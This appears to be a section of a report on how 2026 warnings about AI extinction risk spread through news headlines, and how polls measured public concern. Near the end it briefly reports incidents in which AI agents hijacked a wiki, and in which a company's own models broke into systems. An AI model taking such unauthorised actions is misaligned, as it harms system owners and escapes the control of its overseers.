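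None of these studies tests how much the source of a warning matters. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same warning and changing only the name and job of the person it is attributed to, for example a mathematician, a company executive or a former employee. The executive knows the technology but sells it, the mathematician is independent but knows less about how AI systems behave, and the former employee has inside knowledge but may hold a grudge. A current employee's motives are even harder to judge. Axios reports that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of extinction in September 2026, many people took it for either a communications blunder or calculated marketing before the company sold shares to the public.

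A 2025 experiment tested how 2,142 Americans responded to news about AI's effect on the environment. Four groups read either good or bad news from either a scientist or a journalist, and a fifth group read no such news. This design let the researchers separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger. Researchers could use the same design to test extinction warnings.

It would also be useful for experiments to vary the stated probability of extinction. A 50% chance may alarm readers more than a 5% chance, or it may seem so implausible that they dismiss the speaker. The best figure for getting attention could differ between mathematicians and executives.

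Another approach is to tell people what scientists as a group think. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments that tested messages about scientific agreement on beneficial uses of AI. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people think that more scientists agreed, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not people's beliefs or hope.

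Climate research suggests that such effects may be small. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations. It increased worry by about 0.05 standard deviations, which could have been chance, and did not directly increase support for public action. A similar message about AI would be harder to write because experts disagree. An honest writer would have to say, for example, that half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more, which may be less persuasive.

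Detecting effects this small requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two messengers, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. Comparing three messengers would take almost 19,000 people, nearly twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi had in their three experiments combined.

Researchers would also need to contact the participants again, because the effects of a single message usually fade. Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered shortly after reading headlines, and the Harvard audience answered straight after the event, so neither study measured whether the effect lasted a month. A follow-up could also measure behaviour, such as whether people had written to a politician or, if they were scientists, applied to work on AI safety.

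## How the public hears and judges expert warnings

Researchers choose the wording that people read in an experiment, but outside experiments journalists, politicians and social media users choose it, and a warning can change a lot before most people see it.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained as a mathematician at Cambridge, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for about three years on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* highlights the line from his posts on X that spread widely, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was describing other people's fears, and he gave no probability in that line.

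Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a follow-up post quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger wrote that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI improves itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying there was "no risk of extinction" right now because today's models can't outsmart people to that degree.

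### What reached the headlines

Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* says in its text that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, that Anthropic had not adopted it, and that he considered current models low-risk. Its headline omits these qualifications, as do those of CBS News and IBTimes Australia. People who read on could usually find them, but many people see only the headline.

Some outlets also altered the claims. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%. The headline of LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* presented the end-of-decade line as Coxon's own warning, although the article makes clear that he was describing a belief inside the companies.

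Times Higher Education reported that Coxon had warned of a 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. This seems to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Coxon's own figure, which he gave in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) three days after resigning, was 10% within ten years if companies don't get things in check. The mistake makes the warning much more severe, since a 10% chance within four years amounts to about 23% within ten if the yearly risk stays constant.

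Axios opened its explainer by saying that researchers acknowledge a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade. This made the warning sound weaker, because even one chance in a billion is non-zero. Axios was more careful in the rest of the explainer, where it said that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

When Geoffrey Hinton discussed the threat from AI on television, the presenter's reaction spread as much as his claim. On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked him whether he had just called 10% a reasonable estimate. He said yes, and she answered, "Wow… oh my God." The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected comments from people who had shared the clip, and several were about her shock. Hinton's reasons got less attention, perhaps because he gave few. He first told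 her that it wasn't worth speculating about how AI might kill everyone, and mentioned viruses and cyberattacks only when she pressed him. Neither of them mentioned that Hinton considers such probabilities wild guesses.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him. In the interview covered by IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could Threaten Humanity*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he tried to avoid giving a number, objecting that a single percentage makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice". He thinks the risk is very low if people take the right path, and could be even higher than Hubinger's figure if they don't.

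An example illustrates his objection. Suppose the risk is 2% with strong cooperation and 40% without it, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall risk of 21% is an accurate average, but it leaves out the most useful fact, that cooperation would cut the risk by a factor of 20. Journalists still had a number to print, because Amodei had given figures in the past.

News outlets report numerical estimates of extinction risk even from people with no relevant expertise. In November Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose fund had once financed AI safety, told a 14-year-old podcaster that the chance of extinction was around 25%. He added that his estimate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on what counts as a catastrophe, since some people might count a future in which humans upload their brains. Mint ran the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of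 destroying humanity*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought journalists had failed to separate what Coxon could know from what he could not. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false attacks on his career and accepted that he could testify to what people at the two companies were thinking. But Marcus rejected the forecast and argued that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. The distinction is useful whether or not one accepts the forecast, because Coxon's three years inside the labs are good evidence about his colleagues' fears but give him no special knowledge of what will happen in the 2030s.

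Times Higher Education presented the mathematicians' letter of 16 September as one of a series of events that began with Coxon. Someone who heard from Coxon and then from 42 mathematicians could easily think they had heard two independent warnings about extinction, but the mathematicians were relying on people like Coxon on that point.

### The public before and after the warnings

Americans were uneasy about AI well before any mathematician wrote a letter about it. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on 2024 surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. It also found that 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country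 over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. These questions didn't mention extinction.

Later polls asked about human survival directly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes one from October 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes a much larger one that Anthropic commissioned soon afterwards. The American news outlet Politico commissioned a poll in six countries days after Coxon resigned. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (in Ukrainian) gives the method and the range of results across countries. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the most recent poll in the table.

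| Poll | Date | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Anthropic/YouGov | November–December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Fears about AI | 27% feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation |
| Politico/Public First, US | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
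| Politico/Public First, six countries | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each | The same | 55–65%, depending on the country |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls asked different questions, so the column of results is not evidence of a rising trend. YouGov ran the first two within about two months of each other, and the share fell by half because of the change in question. One asked people to judge a single frightening possibility, while the other listed it alongside more familiar fears, and it came last. Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, since a person can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely.

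The Politico scale has no percentages, and someone who puts extinction at 1% might well call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake. So the 63% result doesn't show that those people expect extinction, let alone that they are all afraid. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) nevertheless described this judgment about risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror.

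The 63% includes 17% who said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, a far more pessimistic view than Hubinger's. Across the six countries, an average of 12% gave that answer. Some of these respondents may mean it, but online surveys also attract careless and joking answers, which distort small percentages most. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers only random sampling error, not such answers. In a test that Pew reported in 2024, 12% of adults under 30 in an online survey of volunteers claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

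Opinion in the other countries was similar to that in the United States. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (in Romanian) reports that nearly two thirds of adults in Canada, France and the UK also saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found growing worry in the UK after a week of warnings, although "impact" covers jobs and many other effects as well as extinction.

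Politico also asked whether staff at AI labs really believed that AI "will kill us all" or were saying so as marketing. Adults in all six countries tended to think the warnings were sincere. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, because people can distrust a company and still believe an employee who speaks against its interests.

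### Concern, priorities and policies

Poll answers can differ greatly depending on whether people are asked if extinction concerns them, how it ranks among their worries, or what they want governments to do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, but when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In Anthropic's survey, 64% feared job losses, 56% feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves, and 52% feared misinformation.

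Ranking AI against issues outside technology is a harder test of public concern. Jain's poll found that a quarter of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it among their two most important issues. That result is more useful than the 73% to a politician deciding how to spend a year in office.

People also use AI despite their stated fears. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, which SmarterArticles finds striking in a population that fears destruction by machines. A person can fear AI and still use it, just as a person can fear climate change and still drive to work, because one person giving up a chatbot has almost no effect on whether a company builds superintelligence.

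Support for regulating AI is higher and broader than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People who worry only about fraud or jobs can support such standards too. In October a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it under human control. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

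Support for a pause depends on the other options offered. When Politico asked Americans to choose between a pause and further development, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose further development and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans want to slow AI, not stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen slowing down if Politico had offered it, so campaigners who cite them all as supporters of a complete halt are claiming too much.

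People also answer differently when a question mentions rival countries. In Canada and the UK, 53% accepted falling behind other countries for the sake of safety. Almost half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters thought the US shouldn't let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters were closer on the danger itself, with 61% and 72% seeing at least a moderate risk.

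### Posts, books, films and blogs

Coxon's resignation post has over 110 million views, the most of any warning described here. Hubinger's post drew more than 10 million, according to the BBC. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, and one person can produce several, so the count measures exposure and doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached far fewer people, but those who read it spent hours on it. It made The New York Times bestseller list soon after it came out in September 2025. That list ranks books by sales over a short period, and many buyers never finish the books they buy. The jacket carried praise from two scientists outside AI, the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, though publishers choose such quotations to sell books. Some reviews were harsh, including one in The Atlantic by Adam Becker,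 a science writer with a doctorate in physics, who dismissed the book.

The book's effect on readers is harder to establish than its sales. The Harvard audience had come to hear its case, and months of events had already made Gowers more receptive. Isolating its effect would require an experiment that gave copies to randomly chosen people.

Older research suggests that the size of a film's audience is a poor guide to its influence on opinion. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war, in November 1983. Political scientists who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found much smaller changes in opinion than many had expected from its audience and publicity. Films may have more effect on how people imagine a danger. In its summary of the interview *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, CBS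 News featured Coxon's remark that AI development doesn't look that different from *Terminator*. The comparison helps people picture the danger, but it also makes the danger easy to dismiss as fiction.

Online video can reach people who would never open a book on the subject. 80,000 Hours' film about the *AI 2027* scenario, posted on YouTube in July 2025, has drawn millions of views. Podcasts depend more on listeners who already follow the host, and other people often hear about them only through the news. Bankman-Fried's interview, for example, lasted about 90 minutes, but most people who heard about it learned only one percentage from it.

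Scientists' own blogs have small audiences by comparison, but some of their readers are in a position to act. In a guest post on Tao's blog, Green told mathematicians about the Royal Society letter and how to support it. Hundreds of mathematicians signed it, which takes more commitment than viewing a warning, but it isn't possible to say how many learned of the letter from the blog rather than from a colleague or a newspaper.

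### How reporters and campaigners frame the risk

In a content analysis of British news coverage of AI in the first eight months of 2018, Oxford researchers J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

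Those results are old, and a count of the same outlets in September 2026 would certainly show more coverage of extinction, but the reliance on industry may well have continued. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all came from one company, so even in stories critical of AI firms, people from AI firms defined the problem.

In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall covered the same resignation using different sources, people who defend computer systems for a living. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits pointed out that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and suggested that better security might be the more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that 10,000 agents working together will eventually find a way in. With these sources, readers would learn about a problem that people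 can begin to work on, but not much about whether a superintelligence could be controlled. Dinaburg readily admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

Organisations also have their own ways of framing AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: *The Problem* by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. For each text, it examines the future described, whose interests are served, the role of technology, and how much power people have to change course.

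| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity | Stagnation, fear and regulation | Technology that harms marginalised communities |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs and markets | Affected communities |
| What they should do | Halt or strictly control development | Build faster | Reshape harmful systems or refuse them |

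Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the path of technology as predetermined, which narrows the choices governments consider. Their reading of the texts only partly supports this. MIRI wants an "off switch" and an international agreement, which would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome, and DAIR insists that people can reject AI systems. The comparison is better evidence that the camps disagree about what the problem is. Because it uses only one text for each camp, it can't show how common each camp's framing is in the news, or whether readers adopt it.

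### How political leaders answered

Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the same warnings. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology are clear about the danger, Europe should be too, and she invited the leading labs to talks. Trump called the warnings a hoax, which according to Digi24 ended any prospect of a quick agreement between the American parties on regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI labs use, and the former White House adviser David Sacks accused those who were worried of exaggerating.

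Other politicians went ahead without the president. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an order to speed up new oversight standards and ask state agencies whether the most advanced models need a mandatory off switch. The British government replied more cautiously. A spokesperson told CBS News that the UK would keep testing the most advanced models and that no country could deal with the risks alone.

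At a protest outside the European Parliament, Didier Coeurnelle of PauseAI Belgium applied Hubinger's number to air travel, saying that nobody would board a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding. But engineers can calculate a plane's risk from millions of flights, whereas Hubinger was stating a personal belief about something that has never happened.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, thought the Politico poll showed a classic technology panic. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, and predicted that "experience will catch up" with fear. Experience may ease fears about everyday use, but a good experience with a chatbot isn't evidence about superintelligence, and Hubinger and Coxon had far more experience of AI than most people.

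### Did the warnings move opinion?

Pollsters can't show that a warning changed opinion unless they asked the same question before and after it. Quinnipiac asked one such question in March and September. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The attack on Hugging Face, the Navier–Stokes announcement and Coxon's resignation all came between the two polls, so none of them seems to have had a large and lasting effect on answers to that question. Worry about extinction could still have risen, since people can fear for humanity's future while expecting no harm to their own daily lives.

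Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the warnings. Coxon resigned the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. The weekend before, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and in the same week Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its own models. The warnings also spread news of the incidents. In Engagious's August focus groups, most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face attack. Many people probably learned of the attack and the warning together, from stories about Coxon, who named the attack as one of his reasons for speaking out.

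Politico's pollsters finished their interviews on 15 September, the day before the mathematicians' letter went to Paul Nurse, so the letter is unlikely to have influenced that poll's result.

A survey already in progress on 8 September would be more informative, because researchers could compare people who answered just before the resignation with similar people who answered just after. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about four points, so the survey would miss small effects. It would also combine the effects of Coxon and Navier–Stokes. Pollsters could partly separate them by asking people which they had heard about, though people who follow the news closely would probably have heard about both.
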